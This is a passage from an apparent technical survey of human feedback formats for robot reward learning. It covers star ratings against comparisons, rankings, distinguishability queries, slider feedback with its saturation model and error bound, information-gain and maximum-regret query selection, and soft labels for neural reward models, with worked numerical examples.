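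The study randomly assigned people to one of two groups. People in the rating group watched one attempt at a time and rated it from one star ("not good at all") to five ("very good"). After every ten attempts, the program averaged the ten movements, giving more weight to those with higher ratings, and tried new variations around that average.

People in the comparison group watched two attempts, which the program made by changing the current movement in opposite directions. They picked the better one, and the program continued from that one. Both groups stopped after five hits in a row or 80 attempts. Neither program learned a reward model, so the experiment tests how well the two kinds of answer guide the robot's movements directly.

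Pepper first caught the ball after about 19 attempts on average in the comparison group, against 36 in the rating group. To check whether the comparison program was simply the better algorithm, Hindemith and colleagues replaced the people with two cameras that measured how close the ball came to the cup, and ran each program 30 times.

| Source of feedback | Average attempt of first hit | Average share of attempts that hit |
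|---|---|---|
| People, star ratings | 36.0 | 18% |
| People, comparisons | 18.9 | 30% |
| Cameras, measured distance | 24.1 | 25% |
| Cameras, comparisons | 27.9 | 19% |

Both differences were statistically significant with people. With cameras, the advantage of comparisons disappeared, and the program that used measured distances had a significantly higher share of hits. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that comparisons worked better in the main study because of the people, not the algorithm.

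Interviews suggest one reason. At first, many people in the rating group gave high ratings when the ball came close to the rim, but after the first hit they gave them only when it landed in the cup. (The paper's text puts the number at ten, while its table counts six who changed strategy.) Nobody in the comparison group reported changing strategy. Two people in the rating group also gave Pepper extra stars to motivate it. If a team trained a reward model on ratings like these, two nearly identical near misses could have very different labels, depending on when they happened.

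The camera test doesn't fully explain the result. The cameras gave the rating program exact distances, whereas people could choose from only five answers. Some of the rating group's disadvantage may therefore come from the coarse scale rather than from changing standards. Rounding the cameras' distances to five levels would have separated the two explanations. The study also isn't evidence against sliders or graded comparisons, because people using those formats still compare two attempts.

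A team can't rely on its users to notice that one format teaches the robot better. The rating and comparison groups did not differ significantly in how demanding, usable or satisfying they found the task, and they spent similar amounts of time on it, averaging 389 seconds with ratings and 432 with comparisons. Several people who made comparisons complained that the two movements looked too similar or that it was hard to judge between them.

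Single ratings still make sense when a second attempt is expensive or unsafe, or when people need to say whether a behaviour is acceptable at all. A comparison can't reveal that both behaviours were dangerous. To keep ratings consistent, the interface could show a fixed example for each number of stars and ask people to rate some earlier clips again.

### Ranking several behaviours

In a ranking, the person puts three or more behaviours in order. The program can store the whole order or break it into pairs. Rankings of three, four and five behaviours imply 3, 6 and 10 pairwise answers. These answers aren't independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. A ranking of five therefore gives at most 6.9 bits of information, while ten independent comparisons could give up to 10.

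The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. It treats the person as picking the best behaviour, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three behaviours with total rewards R_A, R_B and R_C, the chance of the order A, B, C is

P(A, B, C) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) + exp(R_C)) × exp(R_B) / (exp(R_B) + exp(R_C)).

With rewards of 3, 1 and 0, this is 0.84 × 0.73, or about 0.62. As with pairs, the mistakes people make in repeated rankings can reveal the sizes of the gaps. A single ranking shows only that the gap between the top and bottom behaviours is at least as large as any other gap in the group, not whether the middle one is close to the top or the bottom.

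*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested rankings on simulated robot-arm tasks, using a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in place of people. The model ranked three, four or five still images by how far the robot had got with the task. In each of the three tasks, at least one ranking length matched or beat the other methods, and the best ranking set-up reached a mean success rate of 86%. This comparison somewhat favours rankings, because it counts the best of three ranking lengths in each task. A version that broke the rankings into pairs was also competitive, so any gain may come from getting more answers per question rather than from the Plackett–Luce model.

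People may benefit less from ranking than vision-language models do. Katkuri and colleagues point out that people, unlike these models, get tired, and that a full ranking is hard to give when the differences are subtle. Four robot videos also take longer to watch than four images and are harder to remember. Rankings suit behaviours that a person can take in at a glance, such as final arrangements of objects on a table.

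### Comparing two pairs

The *distinguishability query* of Feng and colleagues obtains information about preference strength without requiring a number or a degree. The person sees two pairs of trajectories and says which pair's trajectories are easier to tell apart. They then say which trajectory they prefer in that pair, and never have to judge the harder pair.

Suppose one pair shows a cup in the middle of its saucer and a cup on the floor, while the other shows a centred cup and a slightly off-centre one. A person will probably find the first pair easier and prefer the centred cup. The program stores both answers. If the easier pair is the one with the larger reward gap, then

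R(centred) − R(floor) > |R(centred) − R(off-centre)|.

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, since the person hasn't said which cup they prefer in the harder pair. But because the centred cup appears in both pairs, the inequality also implies that the off-centre cup is better than the one on the floor, even though the person never compared those two directly.

Feng and colleagues connect their query to utility differences, the subject of Suppes and Winet's theory. As in that theory, a single answer shows which of two differences is larger, but not how many times larger. Finding the ratio requires further questions with intermediate outcomes.

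One simple way to train on these answers is to extend the Bradley–Terry model. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the reward gaps in the two pairs. The chance that the person finds pair 1 easier could then be

P(pair 1 is easier) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(|Δ₁| − |Δ₂|))).

If the person chooses pair 1 and prefers its first trajectory, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of choosing pair 1, plus the usual Bradley–Terry loss for the preference. For gaps of 3 and 0.4, the formula gives a 93% chance that the person chooses the pair with the larger gap. The Bradley–Terry loss is still needed because swapping the two trajectories in pair 1 changes the sign of Δ₁ but not its size.

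A distinguishability query can give at most two bits, the same as two binary comparisons, and the person has to watch four clips either way. With the query, the person in effect skips the harder pair. The team learns that the preference in that pair is weaker than in the other, but not which clip the person prefers. This is a good trade if the person would have been guessing about that pair anyway.

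The choice of pairs matters a great deal. A program that looks only for questions on which its reward models disagree may end up showing people clips that look identical. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* favours choosing questions by *mutual information*, which measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward function:

expected information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the reward function were known.

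The second term is large when even a person with settled preferences would answer almost at random, so the program avoids such questions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* finds that this uses data more efficiently and produces easier questions. Feng and colleagues developed a selection scheme for distinguishability queries that is also meant to balance how informative a question is against how easy it is.

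Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots learning to move or to manipulate objects. They report that it learned faster than earlier methods and produced questions that were easier for people to answer. They consider it particularly promising for classical control, a group of small standard problems, such as balancing a pole, where the agent has to weigh outcomes by their size as well as their order. This fits the idea that preference strength helps most when outcomes are uncertain, but the faster learning could also come from easier questions and fewer mistakes. To separate these effects, one could train on the same preferences with and without the information about which pair was easier.

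The format depends on easier comparisons having larger reward gaps. *DAPPER*'s experiment gives this some support, since people found two behaviours easier to tell apart as the difference between them grew. However, the experiment had a single target, and every difference it measured was relevant to that target. In a real task, people can easily tell a red robot from a blue one even if both do equally good work. The instructions should therefore have people choose the pair in which it is easier to say which behaviour is *better*, not the pair that looks more different.

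Even with careful wording, a large gap between two behaviours can be hard to judge. Lyu and colleagues' participants said they would care about how hard the robot presses on an object, but a video doesn't show this, so both clips may look fine even when one robot is about to crush a cup. Some comparisons are also hard because they involve a trade-off, such as between speed and gentleness. A person may struggle with such a pair because the two behaviours are about equally good, or because they haven't decided how much speed matters to them.

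Very large gaps are a problem too. In *DAPPER*, people could tell every pair apart beyond a certain difference. If a comparison involving a dropped cup and one involving a serious collision are both this obvious, the person's choice of the "easier" one may mean very little. Such gaps are often the ones that matter most for a robot that takes risks. A team could instead ask which of the two differences is more important. That question is closer to preference strength, though it is harder to answer because the person has to think about both pairs.

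Distinguishability queries work well when many pairs are hard to judge, clips are short, and people dislike putting a number on their preferences. They are less suitable for long videos. Lyu and colleagues' participants needed 26 seconds per pair, so two pairs would take most of a minute.

### The formats side by side

| Format | What an answer reveals about the reward gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
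| Binary comparison | Its direction | A single answer is the same for a small gap and a large one |
| Three-way choice | Its direction, or that the gap is small | All clear preferences look alike, and "about equal" can hide confusion |
| Graded categories | Its direction and a rough size | The phrases have no fixed numerical sizes |
| Slider between two videos | Its direction and a finer estimate of size | People must agree on what the ends mean, and small gaps are hard to place precisely |
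| Rating of one behaviour | A rough size, from the difference between two ratings | People's standards can shift as the robot improves |
| Ranking of several behaviours | The direction of every gap in the group, and which gaps contain others | It doesn't show how far apart neighbours are, and long rankings are tiring |
| Comparison of two pairs | Which of two gaps is larger, and the direction of the larger one | It assumes that an easier comparison has a larger gap |

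## Turning slider answers into a reward function

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) assumes that people move the slider in proportion to the difference in reward between the two behaviours, until they reach its end. The difference at which they reach the end varies from person to person, so the program has to learn each person's scale as well as what they want.

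### From features to a slider position

An engineer first chooses a list of *features*, which are numbers that describe a trajectory, such as the robot's speed. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features,

reward = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …,

where each weight measures how much the person cares about that feature. When Wilde and colleagues had people teach a robot arm to serve a drink, they used eight features, including the arm's speed, its maximum height, the choice of drink and whether the robot hit a pan on the way. The program then has only eight weights to learn. If people care about something that isn't on the list, such as how full the glass is, the program can only treat its influence on their answers as noise.

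For two trajectories P and Q, the differences d₁, d₂, … are P's features minus Q's. The reward gap is then d₁w₁ + d₂w₂ + …. The slider runs from −1 (strong preference for Q) to 1 (strong preference for P).

Two more quantities link the gap to the slider. The *maximum reward gap*, δ, is the difference in reward between the person's favourite trajectory and their least favourite, out of all those the robot could produce. The *saturation parameter*, α, is the fraction of δ at which the person first pushes the slider to the end. It is above 0 and at most 1. Without noise, the person's answer is

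ψ = (reward of P − reward of Q) / (αδ),

except that any gap larger than αδ gives an answer of 1 or −1. The product αδ is the person's *saturation gap*. Someone with α = 1 saves the ends of the slider for a comparison between the best and worst trajectories, while someone with α = 0.25 goes to the end for any gap at least a quarter of that size.

Measuring gaps against δ makes the unit of reward irrelevant. If every weight doubles, every reward gap and δ double too, so the predicted answers stay the same. The program can therefore scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. But δ also depends on which trajectories the robot can produce. If the engineer adds a disastrous one, δ may grow, even though a person who has never seen that trajectory won't move the slider any differently. If δ grows, the fitted α has to fall to compensate.

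Proportionality is a strong assumption. It requires the person to move the handle twice as far when the gap in reward between two behaviours is twice as large, and to treat both halves of the slider alike. If someone drags the handle well away from the middle for even a slight preference, small gaps look larger than they are.

### Noise, steps and the posterior

People don't place a handle exactly, so Wilde and colleagues add Gaussian noise to ψ, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The program then rounds the result to the nearest step of the slider. With steps of 0.1, as in their user studies, the slider has 21 positions.

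With a step of 1, the slider has only the positions −1, 0 and 1, so a three-way choice is a special case of the model. The person then answers "about equal" whenever the noisy position is within half a unit of the middle. Without noise, this happens when the gap is less than half the saturation gap.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, had modelled three-way choice differently, by extending the Bradley–Terry model. If clip 1's reward is higher by Δ, and t is the smallest difference that the person can perceive, then

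P(person prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − Δ)).

The formula for clip 2 has −Δ in place of Δ, and "about equal" takes the remaining probability. With t = 1, a person calls two equally good clips "about equal" 46% of the time, and clips with a gap of 3 about 10% of the time. Here too, the program can learn a separate threshold for each person.

To learn from slider answers, the program keeps a *posterior*, which is the probability it assigns to each combination of weights and saturation parameter in light of the answers so far. Each combination predicts a slider position for each pair of trajectories. The program works out how probable it is that noise and rounding would turn the predicted position into the recorded one, and multiplies these probabilities together:

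posterior(w, α) ∝ prior(w) × prior(α) × P(answer 1 | w, α) × P(answer 2 | w, α) × …

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the priors are the probabilities before any answers are given. If an answer is between the ends of the slider, its probability is the area under the bell curve within half a step of the recorded position. If it is at one end, its probability is the area under the whole tail of the curve, from half a step inside that end outwards, because noise cannot push the handle past the end.

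The program doesn't know the person's true weights, so it cannot compute their δ, but it can compute one for each candidate set of weights. To do this, it finds the best and worst trajectories under those weights and takes the difference between their rewards. In practice it uses a random sample of candidates, and after the last question it returns their average weights.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* restates the model for any reward function with a fixed set of parameters, not only weighted sums. But it says that this kind of learning becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, which rules out most neural networks.

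### What one answer leaves possible

Suppose a robot carries a cup, and a person cares about two features, how steadily it moves and how fast. The true weights are 0.8 for steadiness and 0.6 for speed. Trajectory P is steadier than Q by 0.6 but slower by 0.3, so the feature difference is (0.6, −0.3) and the reward gap is

0.6 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.48 − 0.18 = 0.30.

If the person's saturation gap is 0.5, they put the handle at 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6.

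A binary answer would only record that P is better, which means that 0.6w₁ − 0.3w₂ is at least 0, or that w₂ is at most 2w₁. If neither weight is negative and the vector has length 1, all weight vectors from (1, 0) to about (0.45, 0.89) still fit that answer, and they cover about 70% of the possible directions.

A program that knows the saturation gap learns much more from the slider. The answer of 0.6 means that the gap is 0.30, so

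0.6w₁ − 0.3w₂ = 0.30, or w₂ = 2w₁ − 1.

Only two vectors of length 1, (0.8, 0.6) and (0, −1), satisfy this. The second has a negative weight, which leaves the true weights, (0.8, 0.6).

The same geometry holds with more features. A binary answer leaves a *half-space*, everything on one side of a flat boundary through the point where all weights are zero. An answer inside the slider leaves a *hyperplane*, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space, such as a line for two weights or a plane for three. Further binary answers can shrink the remaining region but don't reduce its dimension, while each answer inside the slider that adds new information removes one dimension. If a task has ten features, ten such slider answers determine all the weights, provided that the answers are exact and the saturation gap is known.

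An answer at the end of the slider also leaves a half-space, but a smaller one than a binary answer does. If the person in the example had a saturation gap of 0.25, they would push the handle to 1, and the program would learn that the reward gap is at least 0.25. Everything from (1, 0) to about (0.75, 0.66) would still fit.

Rounding turns the line into a narrow band. On a slider with steps of 0.1, a recorded 0.6 could stand for any value between 0.55 and 0.65, so the weights could be anything from about (0.77, 0.63) to (0.82, 0.57).

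### Why the program must learn each person's scale

This inference depends on knowing the saturation gap. Suppose the person's saturation gap is actually 1.0. With the same weights and the same two trajectories, they put the handle at 0.3. A program that still uses 0.5 calculates a reward gap of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and infers weights of about (0.64, 0.77).

The program now wrongly gives speed more weight than steadiness. Suppose the robot must later choose between two trajectories, one steadier by 0.5 and the other faster by 0.5. The steadier one is better by 0.10 under the true weights, but the program computes that it is worse by 0.07 and picks the faster one. A person who saturates early causes the opposite mistake.

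| Person's saturation gap | Their answer | Weights inferred by a program that assumes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | Between (0.96, 0.26) and (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | (0.64, 0.77) |

A second question can settle the matter. Suppose that two more trajectories differ only in speed, by 0.5. The reward gap is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, the same as before, so the person who saturates at 1.0 puts the handle at 0.3 again. Whatever their scale, two equal answers inside the slider mean two equal gaps:

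0.6w₁ − 0.3w₂ = 0.5w₂, so w₂ = 0.75w₁.

The only positive weight vector of length 1 that fits is (0.8, 0.6). The program can then calculate the scale, because a gap of 0.30 that moves the handle by 0.3 implies a saturation gap of 1.0. If it had assumed a saturation gap of 0.5, the two answers would have given weights of (0.4, 0.3). That vector has length 0.5 instead of 1, so the assumption must be wrong.

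This works because the ratio of two answers between the slider's ends doesn't depend on the person's scale. Wilde and colleagues point out that α and δ appear only as a product, so the program can treat the saturation gap as one extra unknown alongside the weights. An answer between the ends then defines a hyperplane in the combined space of the weights and the gap.

One answer is less informative about the weights when the person's scale is unknown. An answer of 0.3 shows that the reward gap is positive and at most 0.3 times the maximum gap, since nobody's saturation gap exceeds the maximum. An answer of 1 rules out only the weights that a binary answer would, because the person might move the slider to the end for the slightest preference. The posterior still shifts towards larger gaps, since they are compatible with more values of α. A project that asks each person only one or two questions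 will therefore lose much of the information the slider could provide.

### The error bound

Wilde and colleagues prove that, if people answer without noise, the worst-case error from slider answers is never larger than from binary answers to the same set of questions. The *worst-case error* is the largest error among all the weights that fit the answers. The error is 1 minus the *alignment*, which is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors, so the error is 0 when the two vectors point the same way.

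To prove it, take one question and suppose that the person prefers P, or is indifferent. A binary answer in favour of P leaves the weights for which

d₁w₁ + d₂w₂ + … ≥ 0.

If the slider is at the end, weights fit the answer when the left-hand side is at least αδ. If the slider is at a position ψ from 0 up to but not including 1, weights fit when the left-hand side equals ψαδ. Since α is positive and δ can't be negative, both αδ and ψαδ are at least 0, so all weights that fit the slider answer also fit the binary one.

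The slider's set of weights is therefore contained in the binary set for every question. The program keeps only the weights that fit every answer, so this is still true after several questions. The largest error in the slider's set therefore can't exceed the largest error in the binary set, which completes the proof. The argument also works for other measures of error, such as the reward the robot loses by acting on the learned weights.

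The theorem concerns the worst weights that fit the answers, so it alone doesn't guarantee that the slider gives a better estimate. Suppose the saturation gap of the person who answers 0.3 is known only to be between 0 and 1. Measured as an angle from the steadiness axis, their true weights are at 37°. The binary answer allows any angle from 0° to 63°, and the slider answer allows any angle from 37° to 63°. The worst possible error is therefore 37° with the binary answer and 27° with the slider, as the theorem requires. But if the program picks the middle of each range, it is 5° off with the binary answer and 13° off with the slider. Further questions would correct this, and the full method averages over the posterior instead of taking the middle.

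The proof also doesn't require the person's true weights to fit the answers. The inequality therefore holds even if the program uses the wrong saturation gap, as long as some weights still fit, so the inequality isn't evidence that the slider model is correct.

The guarantee does not hold when answers are noisy, because any weights could then have produced any answers. The answers no longer rule out any weights, so there is no smaller set to fit inside a larger one. Noise can also distort a single slider answer more than a binary one. For example, if σ = 0.35, the value Wilde and colleagues used in their user studies, and a person's exact answer would be 0.6, noise moves the handle to 0.3 or lower about 24% of the time. It moves the handle past the middle, which would reverse a binary answer, only about 4% of the time.

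Averaged over the possible answers, a slider with fine steps should still provide at least as much information about the weights as a binary choice, because the handle's position also shows which trajectory the person prefers, unless it is in the exact middle. This assumes that the noise is the same in both formats and that the program models it correctly. If people judge less consistently with a slider, binary answers could be more informative.

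The advantage depends heavily on σ. Suppose the program is given the correct saturation gap, 0.5, records an answer of 0.6 on a slider with steps of 0.1, and compares the true weights with (0.64, 0.77), which predict an answer of 0.3. If σ is 0.1, the answer is 64 times as probable under the true weights as under the alternative. If σ is 0.35, it is only 1.4 times as probable, and the program needs many more questions to tell the two apart.

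Wilde and colleagues regard 0.35 as high and suspect that their noise model is inaccurate. They suggest learning σ during the session or replacing the Gaussian distribution. The problem may be that the model uses the same σ for obvious and difficult comparisons. If people are precise about some pairs and vague about others, a single σ gives too little weight to the precise answers and too much to the vague ones.

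### Choosing pairs by information gain

A person may have the patience for only ten or twenty questions, so it matters which pairs they see. Wilde and colleagues adapted two existing rules for choosing the next pair. Both are *greedy*, meaning they pick the best next question without planning later ones.

Bıyık and colleagues introduced the first rule, *information gain*, to fix a problem with an earlier method called volume removal. Volume removal picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate reward functions, without accounting for whether the person can answer it. If a robot arm could move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, the method might select a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score under volume removal, even though the answer would reveal nothing.

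Information gain is the mutual information described earlier, which subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the program's. Suppose half the candidates predict with near certainty that the person will choose P, and the other half predict Q with near certainty. The program has 1 bit of uncertainty and the person has almost none, so the information gain is about 1 bit. If the two trajectories are identical, the program and the person each have 1 bit of uncertainty, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

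To compute this, the program draws candidates from its posterior. For each pair of trajectories, it averages

log₂( P(answer | this candidate) / average P(answer | all candidates) )

over the candidates and their possible answers, and then shows the pair with the highest result. A question scores well if different candidates make different, confident predictions.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods on people, using binary questions. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

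With a slider, asking about a pair can be useful even when it is already known which trajectory the person prefers. Suppose four equally probable candidates predict slider answers of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. All four predict that the person prefers P, so a noise-free binary answer would add no information, but a noise-free slider answer would identify the right candidate, which is worth 2 bits.

The slider also changes how the rule treats difficult questions. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person's uncertainty falls from 1 bit when two trajectories are equally good to about 0.3 bits when their rewards differ by 3, which steers the program away from close pairs. In the slider model, the noise is the same for every pair. With σ and the step size both at 0.1, the person's uncertainty is about 2.1 bits in the middle of the slider and 1.2 bits at the ends, where noise can move the handle in only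 one direction. The program then avoids close pairs mainly because all the candidates predict nearly the same answer for them. If real people are less consistent on hard pairs, the rule underestimates how much easy questions help.

Wilde and colleagues' version counts information about both the saturation parameter and the weights. The program may therefore choose a question mostly to find out how the person uses the slider. This can be worthwhile early on, since every later answer depends on the person's scale. But a team that cares only about the weights could change the rule to count information about the scale only where it helps determine the weights. The calculation is also slower, because the program must consider 21 possible answers for each pair instead of two or three.

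Bıyık and colleagues state that questions chosen greedily become nearly as informative as the best possible sequence if the program can ask somewhat more of them. However, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* later notes that greedy selection by mutual information can do far worse than the best strategy in contrived cases where each question depends on the previous answers, although it works well in practice.

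### Choosing pairs by maximum regret

Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so a question that tells such weights apart is wasted. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, showed this with a simulated car and 3,000 random sets of weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters. They therefore proposed asking about the mistakes with the highest *regret*, which is the reward a person loses if the robot plans with the wrong weights.

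Suppose the cup-carrying robot can follow three routes, whose steadiness and speed are (1, 0.2), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.2, 1). The weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.64, 0.77) both favour the middle route, so confusing them causes no regret, and the error from the wrong saturation gap would do no harm for this robot. A person with weights (0.98, 0.20) prefers the steady route, which gives them a reward of 1.02, compared with 0.40 for the fast route. A person with weights (0.20, 0.98) prefers the fast route, and the two rewards are swapped. Mistaking either person for the other loses 0.62 in reward, so the combined regret is about 1.25.

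The program computes this sum for every pair of candidates and multiplies it by both candidates' posterior probabilities. It then shows the person the best trajectory for each candidate in the highest-scoring pair. Wilde, Kulić and Smith defined regret as a ratio of costs, while the slider version uses a difference in rewards, which has the advantage of staying the same if every trajectory's reward goes up by the same amount.

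Questions chosen by maximum regret also tend to be easy to answer, because the two trajectories usually differ a lot in reward. In tests with simulated people and binary answers, the average chance of a correct answer in the driving task was 94% with maximum regret and 84% with an information-based rule. Maximum regret led to good behaviour faster in the two tasks with many features, while the two rules did about equally well in the simpler driving task.

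The slider affects the regret rule less than it affects information gain. Regret doesn't depend on which answers the person could give, so the slider influences the choice of the next pair only through earlier answers' effect on the posterior. The regret rule also takes less computation, because the program doesn't have to consider 21 possible answers. But it needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any candidate weights, and it can only show trajectories that would be best under some set of weights.

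Maximum regret may also make poor use of the slider. It selects pairs with a lot at stake, which are the pairs where people are most likely to push the handle to the end. The person with weights of (0.98, 0.20) would push it to the end for the steady and fast routes if their saturation gap were 0.5. The answer would then show only that the gap between the routes is at least 0.5, not that it is 0.62. Wilde and colleagues suggest that future work should design a rule that actively uses the slider's finer answers.

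Maximum regret suits a robot that has to do one task well, because it ignores differences that don't affect the best trajectory. For the same reason, its questions reveal little about which of two mediocre trajectories a person would prefer. Information gain is better if a team wants to predict people's answers in general or doesn't have a planner.

Weights that work well for one task don't always work well for another. Wilde, Kulić and Smith moved the other car in their driving task and checked how well the robot's error in the original situation predicted its error in the new ones. The correlation was 0.92 for the error in the path and 0.28 for the error in the weights. But in a task where a robot crossed areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable, neither error predicted how well the robot would do with a different start and goal, because the original trip had revealed too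 little about areas that mattered only on the new one.

The program also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty for the person's time and patience, measured in the same units as information, and prove that the program should stop once no remaining question would yield more information than its penalty. If the penalty is 0.2 bits, the program stops when the best available pair would yield less than that. A team using this rule should set a separate penalty for each question format.

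## Training a neural reward model on graded labels

The slider method keeps a probability for every candidate set of weights, which is practical for eight weights but not for a neural network with many thousands. A network learns by minimising a loss, so an answer such as "slightly better" affects training only if it changes the loss. The answer can set the probability that the model should predict (a *soft label*), the amount that the gap between the two behaviours' predicted rewards should exceed (a *margin*), the range in which that gap should fall (an *ordered-category model*) or the gap itself (*regression*).

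In the formulas, Δ is the reward gap and logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The *gradient* is the slope of the loss, and its size shows how strongly a training step pushes the gap up or down.

### Soft labels

A soft label p takes the place of the 1 or 0 in the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −p log logistic(Δ) − (1 − p) log logistic(−Δ).

Christiano and colleagues used one soft label, ½ for a tie. For a label p and a gap Δ between the predicted rewards of the two behaviours, the gradient of the loss with respect to Δ is logistic(Δ) − p. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted probability equals p, which happens at a gap of log(p / (1 − p)). This gap is 0.41 for a label of 0.6 and 2.20 for a label of 0.9. With a label of 0 or 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows in the labelled direction. Soft labels prevent this endless growth, even when every answer agrees on the order.

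The formula treats p as the chance that a person prefers the first clip. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) state that this requires the average label for every pair to equal the share of the population that prefers the first option. Individual labels may be far off as long as the errors cancel out. Liu and colleagues suggest putting the percentages in the annotators' instructions, for example by explaining that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that option.

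Under that instruction, people predict agreement, not preference strength, so they should give the centred cup a label near 1 against both the off-centre cup and the dropped one. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, found this kind of ceiling in HelpSteer3, a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers with strengths from 1 to 3. They took pairs on which all annotators except a held-out one preferred the same answer, and checked whether the held-out annotator preferred it too. That annotator agreed 96% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less. Agreement was 100% for averages around 2 and also for averages around 2.8, so agreement rates did not distinguish these two groups.

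A team that chooses the numbers for graded labels itself can easily choose wrong ones. Suppose people would choose success over the slow path 80% of the time and the slow path over a collision 90% of the time. The true reward gaps are then 1.39 and 2.20, so the second gap is 1.6 times the first. If the team codes the first answer, "slightly better", as 0.6 and the second, "much better", as 0.9, the model learns gaps of 0.41 and 2.20, a ratio of 5.4. A robot whose fast path succeeds four times in five should take it if the ratio is below 4, so a robot using this model wrongly takes the slow path. More labels coded this way would only make the model fit the wrong gap more closely. Enough binary labels would have given the right gap here.

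The right code also depends on whether people's answers vary. In the example, suppose one answer in five favours the slow path over success, and all five say "slightly". The labels are then 0.6 four times and 0.4 once, which average 0.56, and the fitted gap falls to 0.24. Codes of 0.8 and 0.2 give an average of 0.68 and a gap of 0.75, which is still too small. Only codes of 1 and 0 give the correct average of 0.8, because variation in the answers already lowers the average and a soft code lowers it again.

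Soft labels also give large gaps nearly the same value. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a coding of four grades as 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. These correspond to gaps of 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94, so the top grade's gap is less than five times the bottom grade's. Recording a gap 20 times as large as the one for 0.6 would require a label of about 0.9997, which no annotator can tell from 0.999.

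Finer labels help when they are right on average. Liu and colleagues used a large reward model to compute a probability for each pair of chatbot answers, then drew binary, three-level and five-level labels whose averages matched it. They trained two small language models as reward models, five times with each kind of label. On comparisons from a different dataset, the smaller model's accuracy was 76.7% with binary labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. On held-out comparisons from the original dataset, accuracy ranged only from 93.3% to 93.8%. The labels were constructed to be right on average, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's grades would be.

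In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and replaced a quarter of them with ties. The smaller model's accuracy on the other dataset barely changed (76.6% to 76.7%), but its cross-entropy loss against the exact probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33. The larger model's loss fell from 6.48 to 0.60. The ties mostly corrected reward gaps that were far too large, which doesn't affect accuracy because accuracy measures only whether the order is right. When trained only on ties, both models gave every answer about the same reward.

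### Scaled preferences in simulated control

Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) ran an early test of soft labels on simulated robots in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They kept Christiano and colleagues' training loop and loss, but allowed any label from 0 to 1 instead of only 0, ½ and 1. Their stated aim was to tell the agent how much better one clip is than the other.

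A *simulated teacher*, a program that answers from a known reward function, supplied the labels. It worked as follows:

1. Collect the true rewards of all the clips and sort them.
2. Find the 10th and 90th percentiles, so that outliers don't set the scale.
3. Take the reward of the better clip in the pair and rescale it so that the 10th percentile becomes 0 and the 90th becomes 1, cutting off anything outside that range.
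4. If the left clip is better, set the label to 0.5 plus half the rescaled reward. If the right clip is better, subtract half the rescaled reward from 0.5. If the rewards are equal, the label is 0.5.

The worse clip's reward affects only the direction of the label. Suppose the percentiles are 0 and 100. If a clip with reward 95 beats one with reward 94, the label is 0.975 and the fitted gap is 3.66. If a clip with reward 10 beats one with reward −200, the label is 0.55 and the fitted gap is 0.20. The labels therefore reflect how good the winner is, not the size of the reward gap. They still carry some information about the gap, because the program draws pairs at random and a very good clip usually beats a random partner by more than a mediocre clip does.

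Cao and colleagues call these labels human preferences, but they report no human participants. The agents learned five standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo (Walker, Hopper, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant). Each agent trained for 30 million time steps with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and received 700 or 1,400 labels. Cao and colleagues compared agents trained on scaled labels with agents trained on fixed labels (left, right or equal) and with agents trained with PPO directly on the true reward.

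With 1,400 labels, the Walker agent earned about 1,000 more true reward when trained with scaled labels than with fixed ones, and about 1,500 more than when trained on the true reward itself. The Swimmer agent reached about 350 with scaled labels, 300 with fixed labels and 150 with the true reward. The Cheetah agent reached about 4,000 with scaled labels and between 3,000 and 3,500 with the alternatives. With scaled labels, the Ant agent stopped falling over sooner and earned more, but the Hopper agent earned similar rewards with every method after 20 million steps. Using 1,400 labels generally worked better than using 700.

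Cao and colleagues also tried to reduce labelling by training a simple regression model on the first labels and using it to predict the rest. When the model predicted 30% of the 1,400 labels, the agents did about as well as before, or better, in every task except Cheetah. When it predicted half, they did no better than PPO with the true reward.

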